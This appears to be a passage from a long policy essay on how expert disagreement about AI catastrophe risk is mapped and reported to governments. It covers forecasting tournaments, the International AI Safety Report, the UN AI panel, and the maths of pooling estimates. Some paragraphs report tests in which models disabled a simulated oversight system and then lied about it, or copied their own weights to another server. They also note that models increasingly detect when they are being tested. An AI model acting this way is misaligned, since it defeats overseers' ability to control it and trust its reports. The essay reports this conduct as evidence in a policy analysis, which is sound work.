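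Apart from a question about economic growth, which has a much later deadline, the most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own risk estimates by 2030, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25 per cent to 6 per cent, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The sceptics cared more about whether superforecasters would become worried. A consensus statement signed by experts trusted by one side would probably do little to persuade the other.

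These scores depend on how people say they will react to events that haven't happened, and the answers can be unstable. One question described two incidents in which AI kills people, the second deadlier than the first. With ten minutes to think, concerned participants gave a median estimate of 37 per cent for the chance of existential catastrophe if these incidents occurred. With an hour, their median estimate was 17 per cent, lower than the group's starting estimate. Some probably thought that such incidents would frighten governments into acting.

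### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups agreed much more about the long run. Both thought that AI would probably outperform people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90 per cent for the median sceptic and 88 for the median concerned participant). They also gave similar chances of something terrible happening over the next thousand years. The researchers counted extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a collapse in human well-being, if AI was to blame. The median answers were:

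| When one of these first happens | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 70% | 60% |

(Medians need not add up to 100 per cent.) In the last row, the sceptics put the total chance of one of these outcomes at about 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at about 40 per cent.

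Most of this agreement comes from the broader list of harms. The groups' final median estimates for existential catastrophe before 2100 differed by a factor of about 170. Including the other harms reduces this factor to less than five, and extending the period to a thousand years reduces it further to 1.3. A panel could accurately report either a huge disagreement or a modest one, depending on which question its government asks.

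The groups expected AI to develop at very different speeds after it reaches human level. The median concerned participant thought AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450. Sceptics expected robots to lag behind software, companies to adopt AI slowly, and some important tasks to still require people. Rosenberg and colleagues warn that most evidence of forecasting skill comes from questions that resolve within two years.

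The two groups also started from opposite assumptions about the default outcome. Sceptics argued that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out, while concerned forecasters argued that many things must go right for it to survive. Suppose each side has in mind four independent steps, each with a 50 per cent chance. The chance that all four happen is about 6 per cent, so a sceptic will put the risk of extinction at 6 per cent and a concerned forecaster will put it at 94 per cent. They can agree on the odds of each step and still disagree about whether the steps are needed for extinction or for survival.

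### Which predictions have come due

None of the project's short-term cruxes has reached its 2030 deadline. (The question about economic growth runs until 2070.) Some short-term cruxes could resolve as "yes" sooner, but people may argue over whether they have. On the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary of the project, one reader objected that one test in the METR crux is much harder than the rest and would take a team of human engineers to pass.

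The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were sometimes badly wrong about AI. For example, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This record gives a minister little reason to trust one group's estimate of the risk of catastrophe over the other's.

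Progress in AI may not settle the argument either. When the collaboration asked what it would mean if AI solved new mathematical problems, the median sceptic would learn nothing from the result, and the median concerned participant would learn very little.

### Is the argument about values?

In *Why They Disagree* (first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong mapped the disagreement without asking anyone to take part. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI in nearly eight years of interviews from the podcast of Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who often interviews AI researchers and executives.

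The models first listed each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unsaid. They labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a claim about causes, a definition or a value. They then compared the optimists' premises with the pessimists' and looked for pairs that couldn't both be true. A disagreement counted as a "root" if it would remain even after the speakers had settled the others.

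For existential risk, the models compared 9,182 pairs of arguments and found that 82 per cent reached incompatible conclusions. Causes and forecasts made up two-thirds of the root disagreements:

| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

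LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about how AI will develop. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and people to find countermeasures to each new danger, as they have with earlier technologies. Yampolskiy thinks AI will learn to modify itself and that humanity won't get a second chance after a serious failure. The remaining disagreements among experts are about definitions.

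Koçak and colleagues conclude that disputes about existential risk are mainly about causes and forecasts, not morals. Their method can detect disagreements over values, because it found that these made up about a third of the disagreements in the debate about AI companions. For example, one guest said that chatbots reduce loneliness, and another didn't dispute that but doubted that a chatbot's company was worth as much as a person's. However, the companionship sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason values seemed to matter more there.

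One objection is that people rarely state their values on a podcast. The models had to infer 42.5 per cent of the value premises. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, so the models probably invented little, but a plausible inference about a speaker's values may still be wrong.

Koçak and colleagues also point out that the adversarial collaboration, where opponents talked for weeks, reached a similar conclusion. This is weaker support than it seems, because the organisers asked for the probability of catastrophe, and people who disagree completely about what matters can still give the same probability.

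Values matter more when someone has to decide what to do. One sceptic in the collaboration wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another person might accept the same risk for the sake of faster medical research. In their Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues judged that disagreements about who is vulnerable to AI were mostly factual, but that disagreements about who is responsible for making it safe were mostly about values.

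The five types of premise also leave out the kind of evidence people trust, which Rosenberg and colleagues considered important. The concerned group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see an AI system do something dangerous first. More research can settle a question about causes only if both sides accept that sort of research as evidence.

The claim that the dispute isn't mainly moral is therefore fairly well supported on the question of whether AI will cause a catastrophe. But a government can infer much less from it about whether experts would agree on how much risk to accept.

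### Who gets onto the map

People seldom change sides after an adversarial collaboration on any subject. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in one, about 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of this last group said they had learned when each side's theory applied, which a minister could find useful even if the scholars never agreed.

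But she would also need to know whose disagreement she was seeing. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people because they disagreed strongly, so she couldn't infer from the gap between their groups how opinion divides across the field. Most of their sceptics were generalist forecasters, and many of their concerned participants came through one foundation's contacts. An argument between LeCun and other AI researchers might have produced different cruxes. Koçak and colleagues had a wider range of speakers, but one podcast host had chosen them all as guests.

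The choice of experts can change the average opinion even if no one changes their mind. In Field's survey, the whole sample averaged 3.13 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, just on the "agree" side of the midpoint. If a government appointed equal numbers of safety researchers and academics with the same opinions as those in the sample, the average would be 2.42, on the "disagree" side. Field published the results for each group as well as the total, so readers can see where the difference comes from.

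## How the international AI assessments report disagreement

Two international assessments of AI now report to governments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, chairs the International AI Safety Report, whose latest edition came out in February 2026. He and the journalist Maria Ressa also co-chair a United Nations panel that published its first report that July. Unlike the IPCC, neither body needs government delegates to approve its wording. Both have used this freedom to set out disagreements about the economy or the pace of AI progress, but they report much less about disagreement over catastrophic risk.

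### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, England, to provide shared evidence about general-purpose AI, systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. An interim report followed in May 2024 and a full edition in January 2025. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) narrowed the scope to risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do and dropped subjects such as copyright and bias.

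More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition, and they had "full discretion" over its content. Advisory panel members nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations gave only technical feedback and had no veto. Campaign groups, universities and AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also reviewed the draft. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate, and Bengio has final responsibility.

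Nobody has to endorse the report. According to its disclaimer, it doesn't necessarily represent the views of Bengio, the other writers and advisers, or the governments that supported it. The writers say that contributors "differ on some points" and attribute only one belief to all of them, that the world needs constructive and transparent scientific discussion of AI.

The 24 senior advisers include Hinton, who has warned that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who expects AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did. Sayash Kapoor, who often writes with Narayanan, was in the writing group. Hinton and Narayanan commented on a draft, but their being listed as advisers doesn't show that they accept the text. Presumably neither objected strongly enough to withdraw his name, but a minister reading the report can't find out what either of them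 wanted to change.

The 2024 interim report printed a dissent from Ireland's nominee, who objected that its language could make the outlook for humanity seem bleak whatever anyone did. The nominee thought this might weaken the report's influence on policymakers. The dissent concerned tone, not any finding. The 2026 edition has no section for dissents.

### Two camps on loss of control

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. The 2024 and 2025 editions reported that some experts thought this implausible, some thought it likely, and some thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

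The 2026 edition reduced these to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. The second group could include both someone who puts the chance at 1 per cent and someone who puts it at 90 per cent, so a minister learns less from the newer summary than from the older ones.

The main text then divides the experts by a different question, whether an outcome as extreme as human extinction is plausible. An engineer who expects AI systems to escape control but do limited damage before people recover would count as worried on the first question and sceptical on the second.

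Bengio and colleagues cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are implausible. A reader who follows the citations can find out who holds each view. But the number of citations doesn't show how many experts hold each one, and the passage gives neither those numbers nor any probabilities, although both were already available from surveys and forecasting tournaments.

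The sceptics' reasons take up one sentence. They argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Different evidence would test each argument. If AI agents learn to work alone for months, a sceptic who relies on the first argument should reconsider, but one who relies on the second could remain sceptical as long as the monitoring kept working.

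The same chapter contains much of the evidence that would test these arguments. In laboratory tests, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and some of the models disabled a simulated oversight system and then gave false answers about it. In another test, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own weights (the numbers that store what it has learned). But AI agents still failed at long tasks and couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. The chapter concludes that current systems can't cause a loss of control, but that the relevant abilities are improving.

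The international AI assessments also report that models have become better at telling a test from real use. This bears on the sceptics' argument that monitoring will work, because a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test. The assessments give the sceptics' conclusion but not their answer to this evidence.

The writers attribute the disagreement to different views about what AI will be able to do, whether it will tend to use those abilities harmfully, and where people will deploy it. They don't narrow these broad topics to a crux like the one forecasters identified in 2023, which was whether leading models can copy themselves and evade shutdown.

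The passage also doesn't specify what evidence would decide between the camps. The writers list gaps in the research, including a lack of detailed work on how a loss of control would happen. They also say it is hard to set the level of ability at which safeguards should become compulsory. A minister could reasonably fund research on both, but she wouldn't know which results should worry her or whether either camp would accept them.

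### Scenarios and odds for AI progress

On the pace of AI progress, the same team gives much more. It worked with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, to present four scenarios for 2030:

| Scenario | What AI can do in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs a lot of help | Airliner speeds, which levelled off around 1960 |
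| Progress slows | Works as a useful assistant that can use a computer and correct its own mistakes | Antibiotics, where discoveries slowed after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Does many professional tasks on a computer that would take a person a month | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at intellectual work | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

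Each scenario comes with possible causes. Progress might stall, for instance, because bigger training runs bring smaller gains or because investors pull out. Officials can watch for signs of these. Bengio and his co-authors don't give probabilities for the scenarios. They say only that all four are plausible and that experts disagree about which is most likely.

Elsewhere the assessments do give odds. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that AI progress would soon speed up enough to fit six years of advances, like those from 2018 to 2024, into two. The median specialist in forecasting AI said 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Forecasters' estimates rose to 18 per cent when they assumed that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. A minister can learn from these few lines what the two positions are, who holds them, and what development would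 change some forecasters' minds.

The chapter on jobs also reports disagreement among economists. Some expect new work to replace the work AI takes over, while others think employment and wages could fall a lot. Bengio and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. They report that national studies in Denmark and the United States found no effect on overall employment, but that other studies found fewer young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. They also suggest that officials track several things, including how quickly firms adopt AI and how pay changes in each occupation.

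So the writers know how to map a disagreement. They may have left out the odds of catastrophe because nobody can check such odds in time, and a printed percentage can look more scientific than it is. That worry is fair, but they could have printed the range of published estimates with a warning about these limits. Without that range, the governments they write for will get the numbers from newspapers.

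### What the General Assembly asked for

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence through Resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution provides for 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country or employer. The panel's remit excludes military uses of AI.

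The Assembly asked these members for one summary report a year, "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The report must be relevant to policy but not recommend policies. Neither the resolution nor a June draft prepared for the UN General Assembly calls for the panel to find a consensus or record disagreements.

In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) says it has a mandate "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements", but the formal summary of the mandate at the back of the report doesn't include those words. If the panel neglects disagreements, governments therefore couldn't accuse it of breaking its terms, though readers could still hold it to its own description of its task. The Assembly could add a duty to document disagreements when it reviews the terms, which is due to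 happen in 2027.

The panel is more independent of governments than the IPCC is at the drafting stage. The Secretary-General chose the 40 members from more than 2,600 applicants, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Governments have no say over the text after that, and the United Nations' *FAQ* states that the panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval". UN staff helped draft the report but answered to the panel on its content. Bengio defended this separation when he presented the report to journalists. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and he mentioned the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries.

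### "The minimum we all agree on"

The panel's members describe their report as "a broad consensus", but add that nobody "is expected to endorse every single point". They affirm "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "not unanimous". They don't say how many members had to accept a sentence for it to stay in the report, and they include no minority statements.

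Ressa gave journalists a different account, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". If all 40 members agree on everything in it, the disclaimer was unnecessary. Otherwise, readers can't tell which findings lack some members' support.

She also said that a group like hers builds "toward the center", which isn't the same as a minimum. All eight engineers who estimated the chance that the dam would fail could agree that it was at least 1 per cent. The centre of their estimates would be between 1 and 3 per cent. The minister would not learn from either figure that two of the engineers said 20 per cent. If Ressa is right that the most contested findings needed the most negotiation, the report is least informative about the views of its most worried members, and readers cannot judge how far those views exceed the agreed minimum.

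The panel first met in March, and Ressa said that the members, many of whom had never worked together, wrote the report in about a month and a half. They held more than 60 online meetings and one three-day meeting in person. A group this new and this rushed might well settle for wording that nobody objects to and put off writing rules on dissent. The July report is preliminary, and the panel plans its first comprehensive one for 2027.

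A government also shouldn't treat the two assessments as independent evidence. Bengio leads both, and the computer scientists Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf sit on the UN panel and were senior advisers to the February report. The panel cites that report repeatedly, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that governments may have to act on AI before the evidence is clear. When both documents make the same claim, the second may add little to the first.

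### Figures for the economy, none for catastrophe

The panel is at its most open about economics. It reports estimates of how much AI will add to output or to total factor productivity, which is the output that an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital:

| Type of estimate | Effect of AI |
|---|---|
| Conservative | Productivity less than 1% higher over ten years |
| Intermediate | Economic output 5% to 7% higher over ten years |
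| Median from a large survey of experts, for the United States | Productivity growth of about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9% to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly |
| Full automation | Output about ten times as high, with real wages falling sharply and labour's share of income dropping from about 60% towards zero |

The panel says these forecasts "span an order of magnitude", but the last one is far outside that span. The figures are also hard to compare, because some are totals and some are yearly rates. The main text presents the 1.2 per cent as AI's contribution, while a footnote presents it as overall productivity growth, some of which would happen without AI. Even so, a finance minister can see at once that economists expect very different futures.

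The same footnote comes close to identifying a crux. In the survey, disagreement among experts who assumed the same rate of AI progress accounted for the vast majority of the total. The panel concludes that the argument is about how labour markets absorb AI, not whether AI advances. But at the launch Bengio told journalists that economists typically reach different conclusions because they have "a different mental picture of where AI will go".

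Both could be right if the footnote applies to forecasts for 2030 and Bengio had a longer period in mind. The minister needs to know whether the dispute is about labour markets or AI itself, because that determines what evidence she should look for. If it is about labour markets, she should collect better data on hiring and wages. The panel recommends something like this when it says the effects will stay hard to measure unless statistical offices get new methods and more access to AI companies' data. If it is about AI itself, she would learn more from testing the newest models.

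The panel treats catastrophic risk differently. It warns that AI's abilities are improving faster than methods for managing its risks, which "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". It also says that the risk of losing control "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that reliable ways to keep control are lacking. It gives no probabilities and doesn't mention that some experts consider the danger negligible. The panel includes productivity, jobs and the environment in its list of example areas where it can't yet draw confident conclusions, but not loss of control.

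In a United Nations press release (2026), Bengio said more cautiously that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI won't cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. Forecasters who put the chance at 0.1 per cent and at 20 per cent can both agree with that. The IPCC's 2021 warning about a 2-metre rise in sea level was similar, but it came with a likely range and a level of confidence that an engineer could use. The AI panel's warning doesn't help a minister decide how much to spend on precautions.

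The panel relies on a survey of expert opinion for productivity, so it can't object to such surveys in principle. Comparable surveys about catastrophe had been published for years, and their results varied with who answered and how the organisers defined the harm. The panel could have reported them with those reservations in about as much space as the paragraph on economic forecasts.

### The critique by Tucker, Dignum and colleagues

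A week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, accused the panel of presenting a "smoothed broad consensus". They work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel. They argue that 40 experts from different fields and regions are bound to disagree, and that the panel is valuable only if it shows where they disagree.

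The charge fits what the panel wrote about catastrophe much better than what it wrote about the economy. Tucker and his co-authors also overstate their case in two places. They say the panel's mandate explicitly includes documenting disagreements, but that description comes from the panel, not the Assembly. They also quote the disclaimer as "no member endorses every point", which would mean that each of the 40 members rejects something. The panel wrote only that it doesn't expect any member to endorse everything.

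Tucker and his co-authors also object that the panel criticises AI companies for testing their own products, but takes many of its claims about AI's abilities from those companies or groups close to them, without explaining how it corrects for this. They think the panel gives too much prominence to catastrophic risk, perhaps because some of its best-known members study it, and too little to the harms of existing AI systems. This last criticism is hard to reconcile with the report's long passages on children's rights, deepfakes and neglected languages, but they are right that the panel never explains how it chose its topics.

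They propose five remedies:

- The panel should publish its method for reaching conclusions, including what counts as consensus and how it handles minority positions.
- It should publish summaries of its meetings and its replies to experts' comments.
- Where members disagree, it should set out the competing positions with the basis for each, and use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is.
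- The UN should publish every member's interests and the details of all donations, and a standing committee should deal with conflicts of interest.
- Governments should pay into a common fund, and the UN should separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which belongs to an office with its own policy aims.

The panel could adopt the first three by itself. The second is clearly feasible, since the IPCC already publishes its drafts and its authors' replies to reviewers, but it would be a lot of work for a panel that writes a report in six weeks. The third would be most useful to a minister who wants to know what the experts dispute.

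The last two depend on governments and the UN. The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not the amounts they gave. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests, which the June draft only encouraged, but it doesn't require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and his co-authors also ask whether governments can filter the panel's reports, as they can the IPCC's summaries. The UN's promise not to review the findings mostly answers this question, but it doesn't settle who chooses the topics.

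The panel's plans in the July report include consultations with other scientists and short briefs on single subjects such as child safety, but not a procedure for recording dissent.

### How quickly the text dated

Negotiated wording about AI also goes out of date quickly. In the February report, Bengio and his colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and recorded a score of about 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. They also reported a forecast in which experts saw a 50 per cent chance that AI would solve 55 per cent of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 per cent by 2030.

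By May 2026, about three months after the February report came out, the best score was 88 per cent, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. That figure covers the test's first three tiers, which include research-level problems as well as easier ones, so the systems had passed the score forecast for 2030 on what was probably a harder set of questions. An even chance by 2030 allows for early success, but people who gave even odds of 55 per cent by 2027 can't have thought 88 per cent by the spring of 2026 at all likely. The OECD's first scenario, in which progress stalls after 2025, was also out of date.

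Writing faster reduces the problem but does not remove it. The UN panel's figures ran to May, and when Ressa presented them on 1 July, she said May already felt "like a while ago".

The forecast was at least precise enough for readers to see that later events had made it out of date. The statement that some experts consider loss of control implausible includes no date or number, so every future edition could repeat it, whatever AI systems had done in the meantime.

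## Which aim suits the question of AI catastrophe?

Neither international assessment gives governments an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is. Some researchers want their profession to work towards a consensus on contested questions about AI. Others would rather show governments the competing estimates and the reasons for them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should disregard the estimates altogether. How much this choice matters depends on what a government is considering. Some precautions are so cheap that they make sense to people whose estimates of the risk differ more than a hundredfold.

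### A consensus led by NeurIPS

Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, distinguishes between producing evidence, synthesising it and forming a consensus about it. He considers the International AI Safety Report the best synthesis available, but he wrote before the UN panel existed and thought nobody was forming a consensus. He wants NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, to do this. More than 16,000 people attended in 2024, and he thinks no other gathering of AI researchers has the same reputation.

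He would start with a working group that meets throughout the year, a track for papers on policy questions, and a public debate at the conference, with surveys of researchers before and after. His two sample topics are technical: which tests of AI models are good enough for regulators to rely on, and how a law should decide which models it covers. President Biden's 2023 executive order used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in training, and researchers disagree about whether the amount of computation is a good guide to risk.

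Bommasani accepts that AI researchers disagree immensely, but he has three replies to people who think this makes consensus impossible:

1. Researchers should try before they give up. Climate scientists also disagreed vehemently, and they reached a consensus through sustained effort in the IPCC.
2. People who disagree about fundamentals can still find common ground. Researchers who worry about present harms and researchers who worry about distant ones can both support better ways of measuring what AI does.
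3. Researchers can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. They dispute how dangerous it is to release powerful models openly, but many accept that the right test is marginal risk, meaning the danger a release adds to what people could already do.

The first reply depends on a comparison with climate science that doesn't fit AI catastrophe well. Climate scientists understood how carbon dioxide traps heat, and they had long temperature records and new measurements every year, but the IPCC still needed decades and several kinds of evidence to narrow its range for climate sensitivity. In the adversarial collaboration on AI, eight weeks of argument without much new evidence hardly changed the sceptics' estimates. Eight weeks is short, but more effort would help only if it produced evidence that both sides accept.

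The other two replies are stronger, but they don't lead to a consensus about catastrophe. Researchers who accept marginal risk as the test but dispute its size have a meta-consensus. Bommasani also concedes that the IPCC's search for agreement may lead it to play down extreme outcomes, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His proposal is much better suited to choosing tests and thresholds than to estimating how likely a disaster is.

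Bommasani also worries that several groups seeking consensus at once would fragment the field. But if two groups working separately reach the same answer, a minister has better evidence than either could give her alone. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for money. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this much as it manages conflicts of interest among its paper reviewers. The funding conflict is harder to manage, because a reviewer with a conflict can hand the paper to a colleague, whereas a large share of the field works for the companies.

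### Bengio's argument from uncertainty

Yoshua Bengio argues that uncertainty about AI catastrophe already warrants attention, because the harm could be enormous and nobody can show that advanced AI will be safe. Sceptics can accept this argument even if they think catastrophe is unlikely, as long as they agree that they can't rule it out. That requires much less agreement than a claim that catastrophe is likely, so the argument is well suited to a consensus statement. Bengio made a similar point when the UN panel published its report.

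Being unable to rule out an AI catastrophe isn't enough to show that AI is dangerous, because nobody can rule out an alien invasion either. Bengio does have some evidence that AI is the greater danger, including the laboratory tests in which models disabled a simulated oversight system. This evidence is a good reason to pay for research and monitoring. But a government deciding whether to stop companies from building more powerful systems has to know roughly how likely a catastrophe is, and Bengio's argument doesn't include an estimate.

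### No base rate and no agreed theory

A dam engineer can look up how often similar dams have failed, and she knows how water wears away clay. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have no equivalent of either. They consider three ways to justify a probability:

- Past cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. AI has never wiped out a species like ours, and the substitutes that forecasters use, such as animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, reveal little about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.
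- Theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an impact would darken the skies for long enough to ruin farming worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model of how AI will develop and how governments will respond.
- Judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor call the numbers that remain "feelings dressed up as numbers". Among AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of the estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent.

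Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the danger of losing control of AI, similarly calls the science "nascent" in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra says researchers have no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a track record can show whom to trust. They imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event. One reports it accurately, while the other never goes below 1 per cent and so exaggerates every rarer danger. If the two answer different questions of all kinds, they would need about a hundred million forecasts before the accurate one had a 95 per cent chance of doing better on the logarithmic score, a standard measure.

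This makes the problem look worse than it is. If both forecasters answer the same questions, with true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1 per cent, about a thousand questions would be enough. A government could run such a test with floods or bank failures, but it would still have to assume that skill at predicting them carries over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities. But the lack of a theory or a base rate is also the best argument for mapping the disagreement. A minister can use engineers' estimate without the details if they all rely on the same failure statistics, but when each expert reaches a number from different assumptions about how AI will develop, she needs to see those assumptions. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, since they want forecasters to explain their methods and evidence, and they praise the 2022 tournament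 for publishing its participants' reasons.

### What one pooled figure hides

In the adversarial collaboration, the median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 ended at 20 per cent in the concerned group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics. Suppose a panel wants to combine these into one figure and gives them equal weight. The ordinary average is

(20 + 0.12) ÷ 2 ≈ 10 per cent.

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. A probability of 20 per cent means odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and 0.12 per cent means odds of about 0.0012. The panel multiplies the odds and takes the square root:

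√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173.

It then turns the result back into a probability, 0.0173 ÷ 1.0173, or about 1.7 per cent.

Statisticians can defend both methods. The ordinary average is correct if the minister thinks there is an even chance that each group has the right number. But it barely reflects how confident the sceptics are. If they lowered their estimate a hundredfold, to 0.0012 per cent, the average would still be 10 per cent, whereas the geometric mean would fall to 0.17 per cent. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay competition, that ordinary averages are misleading when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI is 1.6 per cent.

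Whoever appoints the panel can change the figure too. These are the results for a panel of twelve in which every member gives the median estimate of their group:

| Members | Ordinary average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 9 concerned, 3 sceptics | 15% | 6.2% |
| 6 concerned, 6 sceptics | 10% | 1.7% |
| 3 concerned, 9 sceptics | 5.1% | 0.45% |

The highest figure is more than 30 times the lowest. A panel that published only "15 per cent" or "0.45 per cent" would hide two choices that had nothing to do with AI. If it published 20 per cent and 0.12 per cent with the number of members behind each, the minister could see how much depended on who was on the panel, though she would still not learn about views that none of its members held.

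### How cheap a precaution has to be

Suppose the minister can buy a measure that halves the risk of catastrophe and costs 1 per cent of what the catastrophe would cost. If *p* is the chance of catastrophe, the measure saves an expected *p* ÷ 2 of the loss. It pays when

*p* ÷ 2 > 1 per cent, so *p* > 2 per cent.

If the risk is 20 per cent, the measure saves 10 per cent of the loss, ten times its cost. If the risk is 0.12 per cent, it saves 0.06 per cent of the loss, about a seventeenth of its cost. The two groups should therefore give opposite advice. The pooled figures also support opposite decisions, because 10 per cent is above the threshold and 1.7 per cent is below it. If a minister saw only one of them, her decision would depend on which average somebody else had chosen.

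Now suppose the measure costs only 0.05 per cent of the loss. It is then worth taking whenever the risk is above 0.1 per cent, so the median member of each group should support it. The panel could recommend it unanimously without anyone changing their estimate of the risk.

This agreement is narrow, however. Half the sceptics gave estimates at or below 0.12 per cent, and one whose estimate was 0.1 per cent, the group's median at the start, would be indifferent. The calculation also assumes that:

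- the cost is certain and the measure has no other good or bad effects;
- it halves the risk whichever group is right about the size of that risk;
- both groups value the loss equally;
- the minister cares only about the expected loss, so she treats a 1 per cent chance of losing everything as equal to the certain loss of 1 per cent.

The second assumption is doubtful, because a sceptic who expects people to notice the danger in time may think acting early would prevent very little. The third could matter even more. Someone who counts everyone who might be born in the future will think the loss is vastly greater than someone who counts only people alive today, so the same spending will be a much smaller share of it. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this reasoning can justify spending almost anything on a tiny risk, as in Pascal's wager, where an infinite reward makes any chance of it worth pursuing.

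Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are helpful "even if the risk is negligible". The best reply is that a government that declines to state a probability still has to act on one. If the minister believes the four assumptions and turns down the measure that costs 1 per cent, she is acting as if the risk were below 2 per cent. A reader of their essay raised the related objection that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make things worse.

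Their rule is also stricter than it may seem. It would exclude the measure that costs 0.05 per cent of the loss, even though the median member of each group supports it, because the measure isn't worth its cost if the risk is negligible. It would pass only if it had some other benefit, as many precautions do. An outside audit of an AI company, for example, might also find ordinary security faults.

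Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that governments owe a justification to the people whose freedom they limit, such as companies and users who benefit from open models. On their view, anyone who wants restrictions must first justify the probability behind them. A minister may reasonably adopt that political principle, but it is a judgement about who should bear the harm from a mistake, not evidence that the risk is low. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, whose members expect AI to transform the world much sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor do, also objects to classing some risks as speculative and then giving them low priority.

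Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point when they say that officials misread bare numbers. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a figure about a thousand times lower before calling anyone an optimist. A panel could guard against such misreadings by printing the threshold for action beside its estimates. A minister would then read "worth doing if the risk is above 2 per cent" and wouldn't have to decide whether 15 per cent sounds large.

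### Agreeing that the risk is low

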